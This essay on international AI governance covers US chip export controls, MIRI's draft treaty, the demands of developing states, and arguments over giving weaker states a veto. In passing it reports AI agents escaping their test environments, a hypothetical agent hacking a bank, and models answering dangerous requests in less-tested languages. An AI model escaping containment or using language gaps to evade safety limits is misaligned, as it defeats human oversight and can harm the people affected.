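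In November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes it as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. Beijing has an interest in saying so, since the signatories' measures against unauthorised transfers are likely to affect Chinese buyers most.

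Membership doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. This gave it a voice in the group, but it couldn't stop BIS from putting it under the same new licence requirement as Malaysia in the November rule.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two AI powers, the United States and China, have begun to discuss rules. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said at his November meeting with Xi in Shenzhen that the two had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also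 agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

An agreement between two AI powers would bind only their own governments, but it could still shape what other countries can do. For instance, if both powers decided that developers should not release models above a certain capability, nobody could sell such a model to a Malaysian company.

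On 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. In the text published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they called "the principle of state consent" one of the matters "of paramount importance". They were complaining about the International Criminal Court, not AI, and an export control does not formally violate the principle. But the declaration shows that powerful governments also rely on consent when they want protection from an institution, and a weaker state could quote it back to them.

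### Conditions on market access

Governments can also set terms by controlling access to their markets. One proposal would have them admit only AI companies that accept a set of safety principles. The European Union's AI Act already does something similar. It applies to any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so a Malaysian developer with European customers has to follow rules that Malaysia had no vote on.

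Conditions on market access are easier to defend than chip controls because each government is regulating what companies sell to its own people. A developer can also leave the European market and keep its other customers, although it may not be able to afford to.

Weaker states have difficulty using this power because it depends on the size of the market. If Malaysia closed its market to an American developer, the company would lose relatively little and might simply leave. If fifty developing countries imposed the same condition together, the company would have more reason to change its product. They could do this without a veto, but they would have to agree among themselves and accept the risk of losing access for a while.

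### A treaty that two governments would run

All of these channels work without a treaty that binds outsiders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has drafted a treaty that would use several of them at once (Scher and colleagues). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from developing AI far beyond human ability until doing so is safe.

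The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Developers used slightly more than that for DeepSeek-R1 and other near-frontier models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms and chips.

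The coalition would be governed by an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new action it took. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body, which would track chips, monitor their use and propose changes to the limits. The Council would appoint the head of that body, set policy and approve inspections at short notice. It could invite other parties of its choosing to join its deliberations. Malaysia could join the treaty and send a representative to the division that classifies research, but it would have no vote on the limits it had to follow.

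A state that refused to join would be worse off outside. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, a restriction the draft justifies as "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent dangerous development inside states that never joined. Scher and colleagues would start by offering reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Export controls would keep chips from those that stayed out. If a state worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition could use diplomacy and sanctions, and then "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That wording seems broad enough to include sabotage or military force.

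The AI powers would bind outsiders because a developer elsewhere could otherwise catch up. The paper estimates that a Chinese company would do so in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer might need a couple of years if both countries paused and nobody else did. It argues that one superintelligence, built anywhere, could destroy everybody, so no country can have the usual right to stay out. If the paper is right about the danger, it's hard to see how Malaysia's refusal to sign could entitle it to build one. But if the paper is wrong, the two AI powers would have taken control of the world's chips because of a mistake, and no other government could vote to correct it.

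But the danger explains only why the limits should apply everywhere, not who should vote on them. Scher and colleagues favor such a small Council because its membership would reflect where power already is and because fewer members could change the rules faster. They expect that other states with leverage over AI might join, and they leave the final membership to negotiation.

Another draft from the same circle, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets nearly the same limits on training and chips but distributes power differently. It is a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Every party would have one vote in a conference that sets overall policy. A council of fifteen would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected with regional balance. The council would have 24 hours to seek consensus on a change to the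 technical limits, and would then decide by majority. No state would have a veto, including the United States and China, and Malaysia could help elect the council or win a seat on it. States outside the treaty would still lose access to chips. The comparison suggests that strict limits on AI don't require a council of two, although the AI powers may refuse to join a treaty they can't control.

### Kumar's case against the chip controls

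Kumar presents the fullest legal criticism of the American system. He objects that one state has built a worldwide hierarchy over a basic technology, with no international rule on how it uses that power, though he doesn't deny that the controls may serve legitimate security interests. He wrote five months before the November rule and mainly criticized the tiers of the Diffusion Rule, but most of his points also apply to its successor.

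Kumar begins with consent. The United States sorted the world's countries into chip tiers on its own, and although it accepted comments, foreign governments could not meaningfully contest the basis of the classification. He compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many developing countries saw as locking in the advantage of states that already had nuclear weapons. The chip tiers are arguably worse on consent, since the treaty bound only the states that joined it.

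A defender of the controls can reply that exporting states are sovereign too. Kumar accepts that states have a generally recognised right to regulate what leaves their territory, and Malaysia's sovereignty doesn't include a right to buy American goods. This reply is convincing for a chip that leaves a warehouse in California. It is weaker for a chip that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia without touching American territory, and weaker still when BIS restricts whom a Malaysian company may serve with chips it has already bought. In those cases the United States uses its control over tools and markets to regulate dealings between other parties. That may be lawful, but a state's right to control its own exports doesn't fully explain why.

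Kumar also argues that a middle-tier country had nowhere to appeal and no right to an explanation. The obvious place to appeal would be the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main agreement on goods generally prohibits limits on exports other than duties. But Article XXI of that agreement lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including a war or other emergency in international relations, and trade in goods meant to supply a military. The United States has long maintained that each government judges for itself whether the exception applies.

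A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, when Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking its goods from crossing Russian territory. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed. It found that one did, left Russia wide discretion over what its security required, and ruled in Russia's favour. No panel has yet applied these rules to AI chips. If Malaysia brought a case, the United States could argue that Chinese companies with military ties would otherwise get the chips through Malaysian data centres. Even if Malaysia won, the ruling might achieve little, because a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has stopped functioning.

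Malaysia has a place to complain, but doing so is unlikely to help. Diplomacy has worked better. Partner governments protested about the Diffusion Rule before Washington abandoned it, and Anwar took his objections directly to Trump. But such access is a favour rather than a right of appeal, and a small country without a chip industry or a large Google project would be less likely to get a meeting.

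The weakest part of the argument, at least in law, concerns the right to development. The UN General Assembly proclaimed this right in a 1986 declaration, and Kumar argues that it means little if one government can ration the computing power that a modern economy needs. But the declaration is not binding, and the United States cast the only vote against it. Kumar tries to strengthen the right by also deriving it from sovereign equality, on the grounds that equal states may chart their own economic futures. That freedom does not give a state a claim to another state's technology, and when developing countries tried to write economic rights into the 1970 definition of sovereign equality, Western governments kept them out.

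The moral argument is stronger than the legal one. When a country can buy from several suppliers, a refusal by one of them does it little harm. But almost every advanced chip depends on American technology, so a refusal by the US government can shut a country out of a whole industry. A government with that much control over something other countries need should have to give them reasons they can examine.

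Some of the American reasons are sound. Chinese companies have used data centres in Malaysia and Thailand to reach chips they could not import, according to The Straits Times, so the remote-access control addresses a real problem. The exemption for American buyers is harder to assess. BIS may have good grounds to think that Google is less likely to divert chips than a local company it knows little about. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude test of trustworthiness, and it favours American companies over their Malaysian competitors. A public standard that any company could meet would address the same risk and do more to allay suspicions of favouritism.

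Kumar asks for something like published criteria for access, participation by the affected states in setting them, and a procedure for review. He concedes that this would still sort states. The criteria would be open and principled, but countries with more technology would have more influence over what counted as principled. He thinks shared governance would still be better than none, and points to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a later export control group that brought in more states and published its lists. He argues for voice and review but not for a veto, so giving Malaysia the power to block a treaty would need a further argument.

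### What a veto in a treaty body would reach

Suppose Malaysia had a veto in a new UN body on AI. It would reach few of these channels:

| Channel | Who decides | What Malaysia's veto could stop |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | BIS, on the president's authority | Nothing |
| China's draft controls | The Chinese government | Nothing |
| Pax Silica | The governments that join it | Nothing |
| US-China guardrails | The two governments | Nothing, unless they brought their agreement to the UN body |
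| Market access rules | Each government, or the EU | Only principles that the UN body itself adopts |
| A treaty like MIRI's | The states that negotiate it | The whole text, if they negotiate it in the UN body |

The veto would be most useful against a treaty like MIRI's. Malaysia could block the text until it got a vote on the limits or the clause denying chips to countries outside the treaty was removed. If the United States and China then signed the draft elsewhere, they would lose some legitimacy and perhaps some members, but keep their control over chips.

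A veto could also block reforms that weaker states want. If the UN body drafted a treaty with open criteria for access to chips and a right of review, the United States would have good reason to veto it. BIS would then continue to control access by itself, and Malaysian data centres would still need its licences.

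## What do weaker states ask for in AI governance?

Weaker states mostly ask for a part in writing AI rules and for help getting the technology. Very few ask for a veto. The best evidence comes from the UN General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, the yearly speeches in which governments set out their priorities. Delegations mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation, while only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Jahangir and Hendrix collected what eleven governments outside the West and China said about AI that week. In the remarks they quote, no government asks for the power to block an AI rule for everyone.

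### A part in writing the rules

Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, told the Assembly that Africa must have "a stake in shaping the rules" for AI. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had no adequate part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

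IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) quotes Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, as saying that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions about AI. He also pointed to the water, energy and land that data centres take from the host country, and he did not want most of the economic gains to go elsewhere.

These complaints are about exclusion, so a seat in the negotiations and a vote would answer them, even for a government that then lost the vote. But the speeches are vague about how much participation is enough. If the AI powers always ignored Congo's amendments, Wagner could reasonably say that her country still had no adequate part in making the rules. A supporter of the veto could start from that objection, but would have to supply the rest of the argument.

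### Minerals as leverage

South Africa and Congo both linked AI to critical minerals. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, called her country the world's leading cobalt producer and a major copper power, according to allAfrica's *81e Assemblée générale de l'ONU, New York* (2026). South Africa's Lamola wanted Africa to process more of its minerals at home. EFE's *Sudáfrica reclama para África un papel en la gestión de minerales críticos* (2026) reports that South Africa called for Africa to have a role in managing these minerals and in defining AI rules.

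Data centres need copper for their wiring, and many of their backup batteries contain cobalt. In principle, Congo could sell its cobalt only on certain conditions, as the United States does with chips. It would not need a seat in any AI body to do this, and no other state could vote the conditions down.

Congo's leverage is much weaker, though. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and electronics, so a restriction would hurt carmakers well before it hurt AI developers. Chinese companies also refine most of the world's supply. And Congo needs the income from its mines, so holding back exports for long would be costly.

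### Technology, skills and money

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. He asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technology. Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of the Congo gave almost the same warning and backed a proposed UN fund to help countries build AI capacity.

Weaker states could gain a lot from AI. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions. The World Bank is far more hopeful and thinks AI could give developing countries a century of development in ten years if they close their gaps in electricity, internet connections and skills. Both forecasts depend on investments that an AI treaty might not provide.

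A veto is a poor tool for getting these things. Bangladesh could use one to stop other states from adopting a text, but not to make a company train engineers in Dhaka or lower its prices. It would have to offer not to use its veto in exchange for technology, which works only if the AI powers want the agreement. The United States openly opposes new global governance for AI, so a threat to block a treaty will not worry it.

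### Freedom to develop AI

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem". He meant that countries should decide which AI models to develop and how to use them, rather than follow a single path, according to IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026).

This is closer to a right to stay out than to a veto, since India claimed no power over other states' choices. It could still conflict with some safety measures. A cap on training compute, unlike a duty to report AI incidents, would restrict what India could build. The conflict is more serious for India than for Barbados, because India is one of the few developing countries that could realistically train very large models.

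Nigeria objected to the emphasis on risk. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The full text, in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), compares AI to a knife, which an attacker can use to kill and a surgeon to save a life. It attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people.

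The comparison to a knife works for deliberate misuse, but less well for the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments in July, because a knife cannot act by itself. Nigeria did not reject cooperation on security. Later in the same speech, Shettima said no nation can fully protect itself from dangers beyond its borders, and named cyberattacks among the threats that exploit gaps between national responses.

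Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further than Nigeria, promising not to regulate AI preemptively and to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents. Milei distrusts government control over AI in general, whereas India wants to make its own rules. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, by contrast, said a common legal framework was long overdue and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. If they negotiated one by consensus, both Erdoğan and Milei would have to accept the text.

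### Nigeria's demand for a veto

In the same speech, Nigeria did ask for a veto, but for African members of the Security Council. Shettima demanded at least two permanent African seats with all the rights of permanent membership, "including the veto for as long as it exists". South Africa also wants a permanent African seat. Lamola said trust in international cooperation would not return without Council reform, according to SAnews' *UN reform critical to restoring trust in multilateralism* (2026).

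Shettima based his demand partly on the Ezulwini Consensus, the African Union's common position of 2005. Under that position, African governments oppose the veto in principle but want new permanent members to have it, though only as long as the current ones do. They object that none of the five states with a veto is African.

The plan would also leave most African states without a veto. Africa has 54 UN members, so if two of them got permanent seats, the other 52 would have to rely on those two to use their vetoes well.

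The demand for two permanent African seats on the Security Council, with vetoes, matters for AI because either state could then block a resolution that restricted private developers everywhere but exempted the great powers' military systems.

### The demands they make together

The South Centre, a Geneva-based organisation of developing countries, set out seven demands in July 2026. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it argued that a few large economies cannot decide AI governance alone and that the Global South must have an "equal voice".

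Weaker states mostly ask for resources. The South Centre wants more funding for AI infrastructure, more partnerships to build skills, and mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology. It wants developing countries to control how others use their national data to train AI, and to benefit from that use. It also favours open-source AI, which countries can adapt to their own languages without depending on one supplier.

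The other two demands are about rules. One is that developing countries take a substantive part in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods. The other is that national rules be compatible without being identical, so that each country can respond to local conditions. None of the seven demands is for a veto, although "equal voice" could mean either majority voting or a veto for every state.

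If every state had a veto, one of these demands, mandatory technology transfer, could be defeated. It would put duties on the countries and companies that have the technology, and their governments would be the most likely to veto it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the South Centre presented its demands, is a UN forum that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). El Salvador and Estonia, both small states, co-chaired the process, which gave them some influence over how it ran. But the Dialogue cannot make binding rules, so attendance is little evidence of who would win a dispute over a treaty.

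The New Delhi Declaration, which came out of the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026, deals largely with spreading the benefits of AI more widely. It is a political declaration, so it creates no legal duty to share chips or models. Governments can sign such a declaration without settling who should decide when they disagree.

### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

They did disagree in February 2026 over the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly had created the panel in 2025 to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. On 12 February it had to appoint the 40 members Guterres had recommended.

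The United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to the AI panel, although the General Assembly can make appointments without a vote and filled two places on a UN oversight unit that way at the same meeting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition.

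The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

Majority voting gave the Global South a working panel despite opposition from the United States. Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have left the panel without members. The panel's later work has been useful to weaker states. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it published an account of how the OpenAI agents had escaped as the General Assembly opened in September. In November, it published a brief on building AI capacity that recommends countries test AI systems in their own languages.

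Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter", and Mexico expressed similar regret. Developing countries would have preferred everyone to agree, with good reason, since the panel can more easily influence American policy if the United States accepts it. But a group can work hard for agreement and still keep the option of voting when one member refuses.

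The Group of 77 has 134 members, more than two thirds of the UN, so majority voting suits it when its members vote together. They did not all do so here, since Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the group. If weaker states had a veto and the United States did not, Paraguay could still have stopped the appointments by itself, against the wishes of most other developing countries.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about one expert, whom Russia had nominated. The Ukrainian delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained and explained its concern. With a veto, it too could have held up all forty appointments because of its objection to one expert.

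The vote is weaker evidence about measures that would require the AI powers to give something up. The majority could create the panel without American consent, but the United States lost very little because the panel writes assessments and cannot issue orders. If the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to give every country access to American chips, the United States could lawfully ignore the result.

### China's new organisation

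China offers developing countries another forum. In July 2026, 29 states signed up to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing had proposed a year earlier.

Chinese diplomats often speak about AI in terms of equality. After the February vote, China's delegate asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

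Whether the members of the new organisation are really equal depends on how they vote, who pays for it and who chooses its head. Majority voting would let the other members outvote China, consensus would let China block their decisions, and votes weighted by financial contributions could let China dominate.

Even a perfectly equal charter would leave a large inequality outside the organisation, because other members would have no say over China's draft export controls unless Beijing agreed to put those controls under the organisation's authority. An equal vote on joint projects would be worth having, but it would not give members an equal say over access to Chinese AI.

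The 29 signatories are about 15% of the UN's members and a quarter of the number that voted to appoint the scientific panel. Most of the Global South has not joined. Some governments may be waiting to see how the organisation works, and others may not want to choose between Chinese and American systems.

### Small states that want stricter rules

Some of the strongest demands for control come from small states. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, it calls for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards, and proposes exploring a new international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders as supporters at the launch.

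Finland and Norway are rich and differ from Bangladesh in many ways, but none of the three can control frontier AI by regulating its own companies, because the leading developers are elsewhere. They need rules that apply to American and Chinese companies.

Developing countries want such rules too. South Africa's ambassador to the UN, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, warned that AI could have "a devastating impact" without guardrails and cited technology companies' own calls to slow development. Molobela (2026), in *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, reports that South Africa wants a global framework for governing AI, so its demand for an African role in making the rules is not an attempt to avoid them.

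Barbados hosted an AI safety summit with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) describes its aim as closing the gap between growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said small states often get no chance to give their views on rules that affect them. She also wanted buyers to be able to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency, and agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados.

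Guterres closed the summit by calling on UN members to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. It would also include support to help every country put these into practice. Without that support, a government with few AI specialists might sign up to tests it cannot carry out.

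Wider participation could also improve the safety rules. The UN's scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language its developer barely tested. Governments and researchers in countries where these languages are spoken are well placed to find such failures, which is a good reason to involve them in designing the tests.

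Guterres's list does not specify how states would adopt the framework. If adoption requires consensus, Finland, Norway and Barbados might not get one at all, because the United States could block it.

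## What is the strongest argument for giving weaker states a veto?

Weaker states mostly ask for a part in writing AI rules, so anyone who wants to give them a veto has to explain why that isn't enough. The best explanation combines their complaints about chips with ideas from legal and political philosophy. The philosophers mostly wrote about sovereignty or freedom in general and did not set out to defend a veto over AI. In steps, the argument is:

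1. International AI rules will shape every state's economy and security, and some of the effects will be hard to reverse.
2. The AI powers will write rules that favour themselves unless something stops them.
3. Unchecked power over another state wrongs that state, even if the stronger one uses it kindly.
4. States disagree reasonably about how much risk to accept, so no state may settle the matter for the rest.
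5. Strong states bargain seriously only with states that can refuse, so a voice alone is not enough.

The argument's conclusion is that every weaker state should have a veto over international AI rules. Most of its steps are plausible. But a state can refuse an agreement by staying out of it or by blocking it for everyone, and a reason to let states stay out may not justify letting them block it.

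### Rules that are hard to undo

Suppose a treaty on compute caps based each country's limit on the data centres it had in 2026. Malaysia would get a modest allowance and Barbados almost nothing. If governments dropped the limits ten years later, Barbados could build what it liked, but the engineers, customers and power lines would be somewhere else. Losing a budget vote is tolerable partly because the losers can try again next year. A government that loses a vote on these caps may never recover what it lost, so it has a fair reason to want more protection than an ordinary vote gives.

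The argument about lasting effects supports a veto over some AI rules at most, because other rules are easy to change. For example, if states adopt a bad form for reporting AI incidents, they can change it at their next meeting.

The argument that rules are hard to undo also counts against a veto, because going without a rule can be just as hard to undo. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of red lines, particularly for AI that people could neither control nor contain. If one state vetoed such a red line and a developer then built the system, adopting the rule later would not help.

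A veto therefore also imposes something, because it makes everyone else live under the existing situation, which they may never have accepted either. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman makes a similar complaint about the consent rule in general. In frontier AI, the existing situation is hardly neutral. Chesterman points out that a small number of private companies make many of the important decisions, including what to build, how quickly to build it, what safeguards to use and when to release it. A small state that blocks a treaty leaves those decisions with the companies.

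A defender can reply that failing to prevent a harm is different from causing one. The small state isn't building dangerous AI, and it may have good reasons not to spend its own money on stopping others. This is a decent defense of staying out of a treaty. But a state that vetoes the treaty also prevents thirty-nine others from protecting one another, and that requires a stronger justification than staying out does.

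### Rules written by the strong

There is good evidence that weaker states have been absent when others wrote AI rules. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, cites its 2024 estimate that only seven states were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred others were party to none. The seven were the members of the G7, a group of rich industrialised democracies.

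This count doesn't prove that the rules were biased, since China is not in the G7 either and most international AI commitments so far are not binding. The November chip rule's easier terms for buyers with American headquarters are better evidence, because governments tend to find security reasons more persuasive when their own companies benefit.

The United States and China are rivals, so each has a motive to resist rules that favour the other. But neither has much motive to resist a rule that favours both, such as a low cap on compute in all other countries. In those cases, the AI powers will probably write self-serving rules if nobody stops them.

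However, weaker states can block a draft without a veto if they hold a majority in the treaty body and agree that the draft is unfair. They outvoted the United States on the UN's AI panel, though that decision required little of the United States.

An individual veto matters more when weaker states want different things. A treaty might, for example, require developers to train large models only in their home countries and create a fund to help poor countries use AI. The restriction would badly damage Malaysia's data-centre industry. Barbados would lose little from it and might welcome the fund, as might most of the Group of 77. In an ordinary vote, the AI powers could use the fund to win a majority at Malaysia's expense. A veto would let Malaysia block the treaty, protecting it from other weaker states as well as from the United States and China.

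This is an advantage of a veto over majority voting, but it supports giving Malaysia a veto only over terms that single it out. A general veto would also let Malaysia block the fund, or a testing rule that treated it like every other state.

### Power that nobody abuses

The philosopher Philip Pettit has revived an old idea from the republican tradition in political philosophy, that a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is not free, even if he may do as he likes on most days, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted. Republican thinkers call this situation domination.

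Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, prefers the word "independency" for this kind of freedom, since "independence" suggests self-sufficiency. Almost no country could make advanced chips entirely by itself, so if freedom required self-sufficiency, nearly every country would be unfree. But Malaysia can buy chips abroad and still be free in Pettit's sense, as long as its supply does not depend on another government's goodwill.

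If the US export control office, BIS, granted every Malaysian licence application for the next ten years, Malaysian companies would have all the chips they wanted. But they would also know that BIS could change its mind, so they might turn away Chinese customers, or keep quiet about American policy, before anyone in Washington asked them to. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke, 2016) similarly describes how any dominated group may give up a plan, such as free health care, because it expects a more powerful party to disapprove.

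Pettit extends his ideal to states because outside control of a state weakens its citizens' control over it. If another government can dictate Malaysia's data-centre policy, Malaysian voters have less power over that policy, however good their elections are. He thinks states should be able to deal with each other frankly, without one having to plead and another giving orders. Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had "no other choice" but to accept an American export condition. By that standard, his remark is a bad sign, even though he was content with the deal.

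Laborde (2013), in *Republicanism and Global Justice*, argues that republicans have good reason to reduce the global inequalities of wealth and power that underlie what she calls "capability-denying domination". Enroth, in *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, quotes her as favouring an end to absolute poverty and "curbing or neutralizing the power of dominant states".

None of this leads directly to a veto. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit described two remedies for domination: making the parties more equal in resources, so that each can defend itself, and creating an authority that prevents arbitrary interference. A shared regional pool of chips would partly provide the first, and published licensing criteria with a right of review would partly provide the second. A veto in a UN body would neither make Malaysia more equal in chip resources nor prevent arbitrary interference with its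 chip imports.

A more serious difficulty is that if the fortieth state can veto any limit on training compute, the other thirty-nine depend on its goodwill for their protection. Republicans would object to that dependence even if the fortieth state were friendly and never used its veto. By the standard under which BIS wrongs Malaysia, the fortieth state seems to wrong the other thirty-nine.

Supporters can answer that the power is mutual. When every state has a veto, each can retaliate against the others, so no state simply dominates the rest. That matters, but retaliation is a poor check when the vetoed rule would have prevented a disaster. The other thirty-nine states could block the fortieth's next proposal and still be exposed to the same danger.

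Pettit thinks people can be free under an authority without having to agree unanimously to what it does. In his view, it does not dominate its members if they share control of it on equal terms and a member who loses can put the loss down to bad luck rather than a hostile will. He adds that majority rule can fail this test when the same minority loses every time. So a small state that wins some votes on AI and loses others is not dominated, but a group of weaker states that always loses to the AI powers and their allies may well be, and it would have a claim to more protection than an equal vote.

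He also says that a people's freedom does not extend to adding unilaterally to global harms such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. Presumably it would not extend to hosting the training of AI that nobody could control, if that threatens people elsewhere. The fortieth state could still object that a particular cap had nothing to do with that danger.

Other philosophers doubt that domination is the right thing to worry about. Niko Kolodny thinks the main civic evil is the related one of being subordinate to somebody else, and Pettit responds to his challenge. If Kolodny is right, a treaty body looks acceptable whether its members all have equal votes or all have vetoes, since no state ranks above the others. Subordination would still be a strong objection to a council whose only voting members were the United States and China.

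### Governments that don't represent their people

Non-domination is attractive because it protects people, but some governments do not represent their people. If a dictator vetoed a treaty on AI surveillance because he uses the technology against his opponents, his veto would not protect his people's freedom.

Pettit worries that a ban on dominating any state would shelter governments that murder their own citizens, so he restricts the claim. As Gädeke explains, he holds that every people has a claim against outside domination, but that only a representative state can make such a claim in its own right. A state counts as representative if its people effectively control it, and perhaps also if it is undemocratic but neither oppressive nor incapable.

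Gädeke gives the best reply. She imagines a brutal dictatorship, A, dominated by a far more powerful neighbour, B. Rebels overthrow the dictator and try to build a free state, but they can do so only as far as B permits. B was therefore restricting A's people even under the dictator, because it limited what they could replace him with. People under a dictatorship may have no influence over its daily decisions, but they keep what Gädeke calls a constitutive power, the ability to take over their institutions and remake them. Foreign domination takes away some of that power. She makes the same point about lenders who can demand political and economic reforms in exchange for urgently needed loans.

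This argument is persuasive, and it applies to AI. If a foreign company could shut off the models that run a country's tax office and hospitals, a new democratic government would inherit that dependence. So even if the old government was bad, that wouldn't justify allowing the dependence.

Gädeke concludes that the international order should recognise every state as a member. But membership need not include a veto, and her reasoning counts against some uses of one. The dictator who blocks the surveillance treaty keeps a tool that helps him stop his people from ever remaking the state. His people have an interest in being free from B's control, but also in their ruler being unable to block that treaty.

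### Reasonable disagreement about risk

A country where many clinics have no doctor might accept a fairly unreliable medical AI that Norway would ban. Neither government would be making a mistake, because the first country has much more to gain from the technology and reasonable people weigh such gains and risks differently.

Roth (2004), in *The Enduring Significance of State Sovereignty*, defends sovereignty on the ground that states have never agreed on what makes a society's internal order just. He argues that international law therefore accommodates different answers within limits, an approach he calls "bounded pluralism". The limits have become stricter since the founding of the UN, but he thinks other states should override a state's sovereign protections only in a small range of cases. In his view, sovereignty belongs to a territory's political community as a whole, and no particular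 ruler has a guaranteed right to speak for that community.

Roth's argument is strong for the clinics, because if other states set one standard for all medical AI, they would be deciding how much risk another country's patients should take to get treatment. The argument is weaker for a training run that could produce an AI nobody can control, because the people at risk live everywhere. Roth is concerned mainly with disagreement over how a society should organise itself, and the fortieth state's tolerance for risk does not justify exposing its neighbours to it.

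The argument rests on the premise that when states disagree, none may settle the matter for the rest. A single state would do that by vetoing a limit all the others wanted. An AI power also does it when it lets its companies build whatever they like, and a treaty would do it if it bound states that objected. Letting states stay out of a treaty avoids this problem in rulemaking, but countries still can't each choose their own level of exposure to a dangerous system, so somebody's view of the shared risk will end up governing everyone.

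Koskenniemi and Kari have a different criticism of Roth, who in a later book treats sovereign equality as a core set of legal entitlements and not as a political slogan. They argue that this misses how former colonies used the phrase to demand change. This is a problem for supporters of the veto, because a veto protects what a state already has, while countries that want more chips, money and influence need others to agree to change.

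In *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, Besson (2016) asks why disagreement should be a reason for voting within a state but a reason for requiring consent between states. When citizens disagree about a law, they usually vote, and the losers have to obey. States disagree even more than citizens do, yet international law normally requires each state to consent before a rule binds it.

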